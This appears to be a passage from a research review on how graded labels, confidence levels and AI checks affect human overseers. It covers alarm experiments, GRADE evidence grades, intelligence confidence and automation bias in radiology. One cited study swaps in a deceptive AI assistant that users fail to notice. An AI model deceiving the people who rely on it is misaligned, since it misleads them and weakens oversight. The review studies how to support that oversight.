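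Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, studied a simulated subway checkpoint. Students had nine seconds to judge each X-ray image of a bag, and 30% of the bags contained a knife, gun or other forbidden item. A binary aid displayed "Danger" or "Safe". A likelihood aid added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Each student used both aids at a single reliability level of 70%, 80% or 90%.

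With the binary aid, students did better as reliability rose, and they outperformed the aid alone at every level. With the likelihood aid, they did best at 80% reliability and worst at 90%. Their average *d′* at 90% was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone and about 2.8 for students with the binary aid. Students' performance with the two types of aid did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%.

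Students with the 90% likelihood aid could have matched the aid's 2.56 by treating "Danger" and "Warning" as yes and the other two messages as no. They must have overruled many correct messages. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion, which is plausible, but the paper does not break the errors down by message. Each reliability group had only six students. Zhou recruited 21 people, analysed 18 and explained only one of the three exclusions, that of a student who was less accurate than the aid. Excluding a student for this reason is awkward because the experiment's main result is that a group did worse than the aid.

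### Why the results differ

The alarms in these experiments differed greatly in how much their extra levels told people:

| Experiment | Highest alert true | Next alert true | What people could see for themselves | Effect of extra levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bustamante and Bliss | 88% | 5% | Engine readings, on request | Better choice of alarms to answer |
| Ragsdale and colleagues | 90% | 10% | Instrument readings, on request | Better diagnosis |
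| Wiczorek and colleagues, three levels | 88% | 29% | Nothing | Fewer needless repairs |
| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 81% | 48% | Traffic map, always visible | No benefit, worse tracking |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 71% | 50% | Traffic map, always visible | No general benefit, some costs |
| Zhou, 90% reliability | 89% | 43% | X-ray image, always visible | Worse detection |

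Extra levels helped when the higher alert was true much more often than the lower one and people had to do something to see the evidence, but not when the two alerts were closer in how often they were true and the evidence was already on the screen. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the middle alert, amber, marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away. These were the hardest to judge by eye, so the alert directed pilots to the aircraft where a second look would help least. The pilots were also told only that the alert made mistakes, whereas the participants in the Berlin experiments and Bustamante and Bliss's students learned how often each level was right.

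With so few experiments, other explanations are possible. Workload is one, although it seems to make grades more helpful in some settings and less helpful in others. Bustamante and Bliss's students gained most from likelihood information when they were busiest. They had to turn to a second monitor to look into an alarm, and a grade could make that unnecessary. For Wickens and Colcombe's pilots, who had the map in view, an extra level was one more thing to interpret when tracking was most demanding.

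Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit of likelihood alarms over binary ones when checking became more burdensome. A benefit might have been expected, because a greater burden raises the review threshold, which could make grades more useful for deciding what to skip.

### Ignored warnings and trusted green lights

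People neglect the lower alerts. In the three-level Berlin alarm, yellow warnings covered 15 of the 30 faulty containers, and participants responded to less than a third of them. This neglect was sensible under the pay rules because 37 of the 52 yellow warnings were false. It would have been a mistake if a miss had been more than about two and a half times as bad as a needless repair, as it surely would be in most safety work.

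There is much less evidence that people over-trust the highest alert. Participants who could check accepted 63% of red alarms without doing so, and one in eight of those alarms was false. Accepting one unchecked therefore lost them a quarter of a point on average. An order was worth 1.5 points, so checking a red alarm was worthwhile only if it took less than a sixth of the time an order took. Given this, accepting most red alarms unchecked looks reasonable.

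But the experiments by Bustamante and Bliss, Ragsdale and colleagues and the Berlin group provide little evidence about whether a graded scale makes people rely too much on good news, which is the kind of over-trust that matters with assurance labels. A red alarm corresponds to a confident "failed", and a green light to "proven". The alarms in these experiments had extra levels only for danger, so the results can show whether grades make people comply with bad news more selectively.

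The results for the strict binary alarm give a hint of how people treat a green light. About 7 of its 66 green lights were wrong, and nobody in that group repaired a container after a green light. Relying on green was right as long as a miss and a needless repair were equally bad, but would have been over-trust if a miss had been more than about eight times as bad. The participants couldn't check a container, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have checked one after a green light if they could.

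Zhou's aid graded its all-clear messages, marking some bags "Safe" and others "Possible safe". At 90% reliability, about 2% of the bags marked "Safe" contained a forbidden item, compared with 22% of those marked "Possible safe", so a screener with limited time had good reason to look harder at the second group. Without responses for each message, we cannot tell whether students did so. In interviews, students with the 70% aid felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully, while those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice. The 90% group also gave the highest trust ratings to a mode that hid every image the aid judged safe, although few of the differences were significant. That mode would hide about three of every 30 forbidden items. Whether such trust is excessive depends on how much harm a missed weapon would do, but three in 30 is a lot for a security checkpoint.

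### Students, practice and rare events

The participants were mostly students, and none of the experiments used professional operators of the systems they simulated. Ragsdale and colleagues acknowledge that experienced nuclear operators may decide quite differently. The sessions were also short, so over-trust that builds up over months of correct verdicts could hardly appear. Berlin participants each saw 100 containers in the main test, and except with the strict alarm, the lights wrongly showed green for only about one of them.

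The Berlin participants also knew their alarms unusually well. In the comparison of four alarms, they first practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and then saw exact counts of how often each colour had been right. Few overseers get such feedback or counts. Wiczorek and Meyer found that feedback corrected underuse of an aid but not overuse. This suggests that a lack of feedback might contribute more to ignored warnings than to excessive trust in green lights, but none of these experiments tested this with a graded alarm.

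The experiments perhaps differ most from real work in how often something was wrong. About 30% of the containers and bags were bad, and half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. If only 1% of the Berlin containers were faulty, the same three-level alarm's red light would be correct about 14% of the time instead of 88%, and its yellow light about 1% of the time. People would probably start to ignore the red light too.

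The highest alert can be reliable even when faults are rare. Bustamante and Bliss used a fault rate of 1%, and their highest alert was still true 88% of the time because their simulated detector was far more sensitive, with a *d′* of about 4 compared with 1.7 in Berlin. An organisation copying a successful graded alarm therefore has to recalculate how often each level would be true with its own equipment and fault rate.

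## Trials of evidence grades in medicine and intelligence

Participants in the alarm experiments often learned how frequently each alarm level was right. A doctor who reads that the evidence for a drug is of "moderate certainty" isn't told how often that grade is right, and neither is a minister who reads an intelligence judgement made with "high confidence". But these grades cover good news as well as bad, so they resemble assurance labels more closely than most alarms do.

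Medicine has more than 60 systems for grading evidence. The best known is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Guyatt (2025) acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that, after 20 years and many papers, GRADE's guidance had become out of date and poorly organised. Its developers therefore published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in the *BMJ* in 2025.

### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

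A review team rates each outcome separately, because the evidence on a treatment may be good for deaths and poor for pain. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance, starts at "high". Evidence from observational studies starts at "low", because patients who get a treatment usually differ from those who don't, and statistical adjustment rarely accounts for every difference.

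The team then lowers the grade for any of five problems: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, too wide a margin of error, conflicting results, patients or treatments unlike the ones in question, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* also lists three reasons for raising a grade: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or remaining differences between the groups may have made the treatment look worse than it is.

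The starting grades have exceptions. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, in which 1.64 per thousand were admitted to hospital with intestinal bleeding within 30 days. People who have not had a colonoscopy almost never have such a bleed in any given month, so the study is high-certainty evidence of the risk even without a comparison group.

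The margin of error is the easiest of the five problems to work through. In an example from Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the trials have no other weaknesses, the grade depends on which claim the team decides to rate:

| Claim | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Grade | Standard wording |
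|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids prevent some deaths | No | High | "has a benefit" |
| Steroids prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000 | No | High | "has an important benefit" |
| Steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 | Yes, the true figure could be 6 | Moderate | "likely has an important benefit" |

Evidence drops two grades if its confidence interval is wide enough. For patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of steroids led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, the evidence drops to "low", and the wording becomes "may have an important benefit".

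The pneumonia example shows that a GRADE rating, like any other assurance label, applies only to a specific claim. A doctor who sees only "high certainty" beside the steroids could easily believe that they save ten lives per thousand patients, when the team had rated a smaller claim.

Much of the rating is also judgement. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* explains that a grade should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", meaning their overall impressions. Review teams differ, for example, over how many flaws make a study unreliable. *Core GRADE 4* describes one team that required a single flaw, another that required two out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable. They add that nobody knows, or is ever likely to know, how often a flawed method produces a wrong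 result. So "moderate" doesn't come with an error rate, and a doctor can't compare it directly with a threshold for acting.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Andrews (2013) defines strength as how confident one can be that a treatment's desirable consequences outweigh its undesirable ones. A recommendation is strong if they clearly do, so that nearly every well-informed patient would make the same choice. It is weak, or "conditional", if the balance is closer and patients' choices would vary. The panel also considers what patients value and, when advising a whole health system, costs and fairness.

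The Endocrine Society's *GRADE Classification of Guideline Recommendations* places the two ratings side by side, with "1" for a strong recommendation or "2" for a conditional one, followed by one to four filled circles for the certainty of the evidence. All eight combinations are possible, but Guyatt (2025) states in *Core GRADE 7* that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate.

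Panels often make strong recommendations despite low-certainty evidence. Alexander and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates*, counted 456 recommendations. Of these, 289 were strong, including 160 based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Brito and colleagues (2013), in *The Endocrine Society Guidelines*, found 121 such recommendations among 206 strong ones and 357 overall. In both studies, these made up about a third of all recommendations and more than half of the strong ones, so a doctor who assumed that a strong recommendation meant strong evidence would have been wrong more often than right.

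Some of these recommendations are sensible. Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of working against a deadly infection. If it works, it would save 100 of every 1,000 patients, but its side effects would kill one in 1,000 either way. Treating everyone would save an average of 20 lives per 1,000 patients and kill one, so the advice is clear even though the evidence is poor. The same reasoning supports a low review threshold when a missed fault would do great harm and checking takes little effort.

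MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, lists five situations in which a strong recommendation may be justified on weak evidence. One is a life-threatening illness. Another is a treatment with weak evidence of benefit but good evidence of harm or high cost, which the panel strongly recommends against. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence showed it was wrong.

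But fewer than a third of the 121 Endocrine Society recommendations fitted any of these situations. Many of the others were statements of good practice that nobody would think of testing. Alexander and colleagues (2016) also interviewed WHO panel members for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations inconsistent with GRADE guidance*, and some worried that governments would ignore a conditional recommendation. If that motive is common, panels may call their advice "strong" to get governments to act on it, and readers will gradually learn less from the word.

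### What clinicians do with grades and advice

In an experiment in Mexico, 216 paediatricians and trainees read about a child with diarrhoea and marked on a 10-centimetre line how they felt about giving an anti-diarrhoeal drug. They then read a recommendation and marked the line again. Everyone got the same evidence, but the recommendation was graded under one of four systems: GRADE, NICE (from the English guideline body), SIGN (from the Scottish one) or the system of the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford. Doctors who saw the GRADE version moved their mark by an average of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 0.3 centimetres or less in the other three groups.

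That is a big difference for the same evidence, so presentation alone can evidently change what doctors intend to do. It isn't clear that GRADE led to better decisions, because a larger shift is an improvement only if the first answer was wrong. Also, no group saw the recommendation without a grade. The four systems differ in wording and layout as well as scale, so the result can't be credited to any one feature of GRADE.

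Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018), in *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, tested the effect of adding a panel's advice to graded evidence. They recruited 496 clinicians at medical meetings in ten countries. Each clinician read evidence summaries for two treatments, one with a real recommendation. The evidence for all four treatments in the study was of low or very low certainty. The clinicians then answered four multiple-choice questions to test whether they had understood the patients' initial risk, the size of the effect, its margin of error and the certainty grade.

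| Treatment | All four answers right, without and with the recommendation | Intended action, without and with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Oseltamivir for bird flu | 39%, 39% | Would advise it: 54%, 79% |
| Aspirin for people prone to blood clots but without symptoms | 32%, 25% | Would advise against it: 85%, 91% |
| More potassium in the diet | 43%, 40% | Not analysed |
| Compression stockings on long journeys | 57%, 44% | Not analysed |

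In seven of the eight groups, fewer than half the clinicians got all four answers right. The clinicians came from teaching hospitals, and about half said they used evidence summaries every week. More than 80% wanted a recommendation as well.

The recommendation did not improve understanding, and for the stockings it seems to have made it worse. But it changed what clinicians intended to do, by 25 percentage points for oseltamivir. The effect for aspirin is less certain. Neumann and colleagues report it as significant on a four-point scale from "yes" to "no", but if the answers are grouped into for and against, the gap is six points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

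Neumann and colleagues call the changed intentions more appropriate because they were closer to the expert panel's advice. That may well be right for both drugs. But no clinician in the trial received a mistaken recommendation, so the results don't show whether clinicians used good judgement or deferred to the panel. In alarm researchers' terms, the advice clearly shifted clinicians' cut-off, *c*, but there is no evidence that it raised their sensitivity, *d′*. A trial that deliberately gave some clinicians bad advice would show whether they could tell it from good advice.

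The recommendation also seems to have affected how clinicians judged the evidence. Although both versions were based on the same studies, 10% of clinicians thought the benefits of oseltamivir clearly outweighed the harms without the recommendation, and 29% did with it. The effect was significant for only one of the four treatments, but it suggests that readers may not keep certainty and strength separate even when they appear in separate columns.

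All the clinicians saw certainty grades, so the trial measures only the effect of adding advice. The best evidence on the effect of the grades themselves comes from trials with members of the public.

### How the public reads "low", "high" and nothing

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, ran two experiments with 2,140 American adults in the autumn of 2020. Participants saw a graphic showing that eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions described the evidence as "high" quality and others as "low". In the second experiment, with 1,191 people, a third group saw no description of its quality. Average answers on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

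| | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it in busy places | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

A "low" label significantly reduced trust and perceived effectiveness compared with no label, while a "high" label did not significantly raise either. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were good. This is roughly right, but the averages suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. Unlabelled evidence scored about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high" on both measures, and the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from the "high" label.

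The reason the two labels differ so much in effect is uncertain. People may assume that anything in a professional-looking graphic has good evidence behind it, or they may start from a neutral view and respond more strongly to bad news than to good. Either way, leaving out a grade affects how people judge a claim. An overseer might well treat an ungraded claim in an assurance report as sound, even if it has no grade because nobody assessed it.

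The "high" grade added very little trust because people were already fairly trusting without it, so the result offers only some reassurance to anyone worried that a top grade will inflate trust. Each participant also saw just one grade for one claim, whereas the retailer's manager sees "proven" next to "unverified" and "failed". That contrast may make "proven" look much better than it would alone.

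*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three further studies, with a total of 6,489 participants in the UK. All participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was high, was low, or "could be high or could be low". In the final study, the ambiguous message reduced people's willingness to use the figure in decisions about as much as "low" did (0.29 and 0.28 standard deviations), while "high" had no effect. Adding a reason for the grade, such as disagreement between experts, made no significant difference.

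The grade "unverified" is often supposed to mean only that nobody knows whether a claim is true. If overseers react as these participants did, they will treat it as bad news. This could usefully prompt them to check the claim, but it could also lead them to reject a sound system needlessly, merely because its test report had not arrived.

Descriptions of uncertainty without a grade seem to have much less effect. Büchter (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, reports a trial with 1,633 Germans who read about an invented tinnitus drug. One version began "Studies show", another "Studies indicate". Others added up to three reasons for doubt: the studies were small, the participants had all worked in noisy places, and the manufacturer had not published all the results. Hardly any of this changed how effective people thought the drug was or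 whether they would take it. The clearest difference was that 47% of people who read all three reasons thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those who read two, but people who read three reasons did not differ significantly from those who read only one.

An unpublished set of trials ought to worry a reader more than the word "low", but people perhaps need to know a good deal about research to see why, whereas they can understand a grade without that knowledge. The comparison with Schneider's experiments is loose because the drug, the country and the questions all differed.

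The wording of a grade also affects how well people understand it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, 2025) reports two trials in which 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians read a summary of a study of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summary described the uncertainty in GRADE's language, in everyday language or not at all. Participants were then asked how sure we can be about the benefit, and the correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". When the summary gave no margin of error, 21% of Americans answered correctly with no description of the uncertainty, 33% with GRADE's language and 37% with everyday language. The Norwegian figures were 42%, 42% and 53%. Across the two trials, everyday language helped and the effect of GRADE's language was inconclusive. Everyday language helped less when the summary also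 showed the margin of error, because more people then concluded that the evidence was "very unsure".

Holst's results also suggest that people don't always read unlabelled evidence as good. Among those who saw neither a description of the uncertainty nor a margin of error, 67% of Americans and 81% of Norwegians agreed that not enough was known to be sure. Some people agree with almost any statement in a survey, so these figures may be too high. Still, a summary of one study of an odd-sounding precaution may make people suspicious when a polished graphic would not. How people interpret a missing grade probably depends on what else they see.

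### Confidence levels for people who must act

Intelligence analysts also rate separately how likely something is and how confident they are in that estimate. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two.

The best-known failure of a top grade in this field is the US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq of October 2002. It gave "high confidence" to the judgement that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The grade was wrong, unlike the Windows 2000 certificate, which was accurate within its scope. The case doesn't show how much the grade affected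 the decision to invade, because some officials might have favoured war at any level of confidence.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes three questions: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change as new information arrives. A decision-maker needs to know which one is meant. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, analysts' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. That disagreement would be a good reason to wait only if new information was likely to narrow it; otherwise, delay would have brought only the risk of a leak.

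Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the distinction in survey experiments. National security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions differently depending on which of the three aspects the researchers varied. In a second experiment, people with little forecasting experience also distinguished the three aspects when making their own political forecasts. Readers therefore seem able to use a few separate grades in place of a single one, though the experiments don't show that the resulting decisions were better.

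A related experiment comes closer to measuring whether people look for more evidence. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals either numerical or verbal probabilities. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate respondents.

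### The Admiralty Code

Analysts are readers of grades as well as writers of them. Many military and police services mark each incoming report with a letter for the source and a number for the information, a system known as the Admiralty Code:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
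| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two scales exist because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a known liar can tell the truth. In practice, graders often fail to keep them separate. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968), a study for the US Army, found that most reports received matching grades and that B2 was by far the most common. The code is of little use for deciding which reports to check if nearly all of them are graded B2.

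*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which 25 and 27 professional analysts saw all 36 combinations of letter and number grades and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. The analysts distinguished somewhat between neighbouring grades, but mostly divided each scale into a good group (A to C, or 1 to 3) and a bad group (D and E, or 4 and 5). They placed "cannot be judged" between the two groups.

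The analysts were much less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. They agreed less with one another and were less likely to repeat their own answer when they saw the same combination again. This is a problem because conflicting grades are the only reason to have two scales, since one would be enough if analysts could always infer the number from the letter.

People who simplified the four-level Berlin alarm had only two possible actions, so they lost little by merging levels. The analysts, however, were giving probabilities, which can take any value. Their grouping therefore looks more like a response to the wording, since "possibly true" sounds favourable and "doubtful" sounds unfavourable even though the two grades are adjacent.

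The analysts placed "cannot be judged" in the middle of the scale, whereas the British public read "could be high or could be low" much like "low". Training may explain the difference, or the analysts may have chosen the middle because they could see the whole scale. Either possibility is a reason for anyone designing an "unverified" grade to test how its actual readers understand it.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, propose replacing the fixed scales with a numerical probability that the information is accurate, which analysts would revise as new reports came in. A reader could compare this number directly with a threshold for acting, but it would still be a person's judgement rather than a measured error rate.

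### From stated intentions to action

Almost all of these trials asked people what they thought or would do. Stated intentions predict behaviour, but a change in intentions usually produces a smaller change in behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments and found that raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36.

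In Schneider's first American experiment, the gap in intentions between "high" and "low" was 0.18 standard deviations. If behaviour followed at the same ratio, the effect on wearing eye protection would be about 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial would need some 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The second experiment found no significant difference even in intentions. Holst reports that some versions of the text had much larger effects, reducing the share of people likely to wear or recommend glasses during a surge by 14 to 21 percentage points. But stating an intention takes no effort, and nobody checked what the participants later did.

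The more serious gap for an overseer is that participants in the trials on clinicians and the public couldn't take the time to open the original studies and find an error in the grade. The trials can therefore show that a label changes trust, but they can't show that people over-trust it by checking too little. Clinicians answering a survey also have no patient in front of them and no colleague to explain themselves to. The presence of either might make them more likely to follow official advice.

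Some evidence shows what people do outside surveys. Recommendations have changed what judges do in real cases. Neumann and colleagues also cite a study by Nasser and colleagues (2015) of how often countries wrote WHO recommendations into their own policies. Countries adopted strong recommendations more often, but they also adopted a fairly high share of the weak ones, so the panel members who feared that governments would ignore conditional advice may have worried too much. The study did not assign the grades at random, so governments may have responded to the word "strong", or panels may have used it for treatments that governments already wanted to provide.

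## Experiments with people checking AI output and approving agent actions

Most people in the trials of evidence grades had no way to check the grade they were given, but a radiologist who gets a grade from an AI system can check it against the image on the screen.

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Categories 1 and 2 mean a benign result, 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer, and 3 falls in between. People use these grades much as they use assurance labels, because both reduce a complicated case to one grade on a short scale, and that grade largely decides what happens next. The main difference is that BI-RADS grades the breast itself, while an assurance label grades the evidence for a claim.

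### Wrong grades in radiology

In a 2023 experiment described in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
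|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Across all 40 mammograms, these rates mean that the inexperienced radiologists were correct about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. The suggestions were correct 70% of the time, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying them. They chose a different category for about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions, and found the correct category for only about a fifth of those with wrong suggestions.

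The experiment is outdated as evidence about AI. No real AI system took part, and the researchers chose the error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, praises the design but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the experiment opened with ten correct cases to make the system credible. All the readings were also done with suggestions, so some of the drop may reflect harder images.

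*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless vessel as a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but here the false markings are a much more likely cause than the difficulty of the scans.

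In the most recent of these studies, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases as text reports, each with an AI estimate of the percentage risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a misleading estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time with reasonable estimates and 45.3% of the time with misleading ones. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

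Early trainees were slightly less confident in misleading estimates than in reasonable ones, with median ratings of 3 and 4 out of 5, but this doubt did not prevent the misleading estimates from harming their decisions. Advanced trainees' median confidence was 5 for reasonable estimates and 1 for misleading ones.

Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got more than half the cases wrong after a wrong suggestion, so experience alone does not solve the problem. A written report that describes a suspicious lump probably makes a 10% risk estimate easy to reject, whereas a radiologist with an image has to find the lump first. Each group also had only ten trainees, the patients were fictional, and the correct answers were the ones two radiologists agreed on.

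A wrong grade can also do harm without changing an overseer's answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainees gave for revising their assessments after seeing AI output. Those who changed their category gave mixed reasons, including a finding they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Trainees who gave this reason had become more confident without examining the image more closely.

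### High, medium and low confidence

Dratsch suggested that AI systems should display a confidence level, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. A confidence level is a graded label, but the system usually assigns it to its own output, whereas the labels "proven" and "enforced" ideally come from a separate mechanism.

People respond to such levels. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study in which language models gave explanations worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Readers were surer of an answer each time the wording expressed more confidence. They were also surer of answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

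*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied decision support for breast cancer diagnosis. Low AI confidence significantly reduced users' trust in the system and their agreement with it, and users took longer to make a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust only slightly. Schneider and colleagues found the same asymmetry with "low" and "high" quality evidence about COVID-19. The longer diagnosis times suggest that users put more effort into low-confidence cases, which is what a lower grade is supposed to make them do, but they don't show that the extra effort found more errors.

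The size of the effect varies considerably. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI reported high certainty and 5.6 when it reported low certainty. Whether the AI was right made about half as much difference to their confidence.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement drifts towards the confidence the AI expresses. An underconfident person working with a more confident AI may become better at judging their own accuracy, but an overconfident person working with an even more confident AI becomes worse at it. In one part of the experiment, a poorer match between confidence and accuracy was associated with less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.425). This is a particular danger for overseers, because people often decide whether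 to check something based on how sure they feel.

### Whether people can learn what a grade is worth

A badly calibrated scale can still be useful if its readers learn to correct for its errors. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. They then judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after every judgement whether their own judgement was correct.

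| How the AI's confidence related to its accuracy | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scale | 62% | 86% |
| Scores too high | 55% | 87% |
| Scores too low | 62% | 88% |
| High scores for wrong answers, low for right ones | 42% | 69% |

Someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Participants working with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. When the scale was reversed, 44% of participants were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

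This is fairly good news for graded labels. If a better grade does mean fewer errors, people can work out what each grade is worth, even when its stated meaning is exaggerated. But a scale can also be inverted, as in Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, where unanimous votes were wrong more often than other votes.

Li and Steyvers' participants, however, saw the right answer after every trial, including trials where they had accepted the AI's answer. An overseer who leaves a "proven" claim unchecked doesn't find out whether it was right. At a 1% fault rate, even checking 40 random claims per batch would turn up a fault in only about one batch in three. The participants saw an average of 25 wrong answers in about nine minutes.

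People may also fail to notice when a system they have learned to trust gets worse. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant. In one condition, the researchers replaced the assistant with a deceptive one for the last round without telling participants. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, while confidence stayed about the same. The assistant carried no grade, so this is only indirect evidence about labels, but it closely resembles a case where a software update makes a system's top grade inaccurate and nobody checks it.

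### Marks of having been checked

An assurance label usually implies that somebody or something has examined the claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how such an examination affects people who judge the claim afterwards. They gave 162 members of the public answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals and asked them to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw only an explanation from a second AI, which the instructions described as checking the answer.

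| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Second AI's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the first two and the 30% error rate. They show that people with the AI check let through more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the article, although the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

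The same figures give a similar sensitivity, *d′*, in all three conditions: roughly 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the AI check. The cut-off, *c*, varied more, at about 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2 respectively. So the check mostly made people reluctant to reject anything, and had little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is almost harmless if a missed error is no worse than a needless rejection, and the check saved 20 seconds an answer. For an overseer whose missed errors have serious consequences, the time saved isn't worth the extra errors missed.

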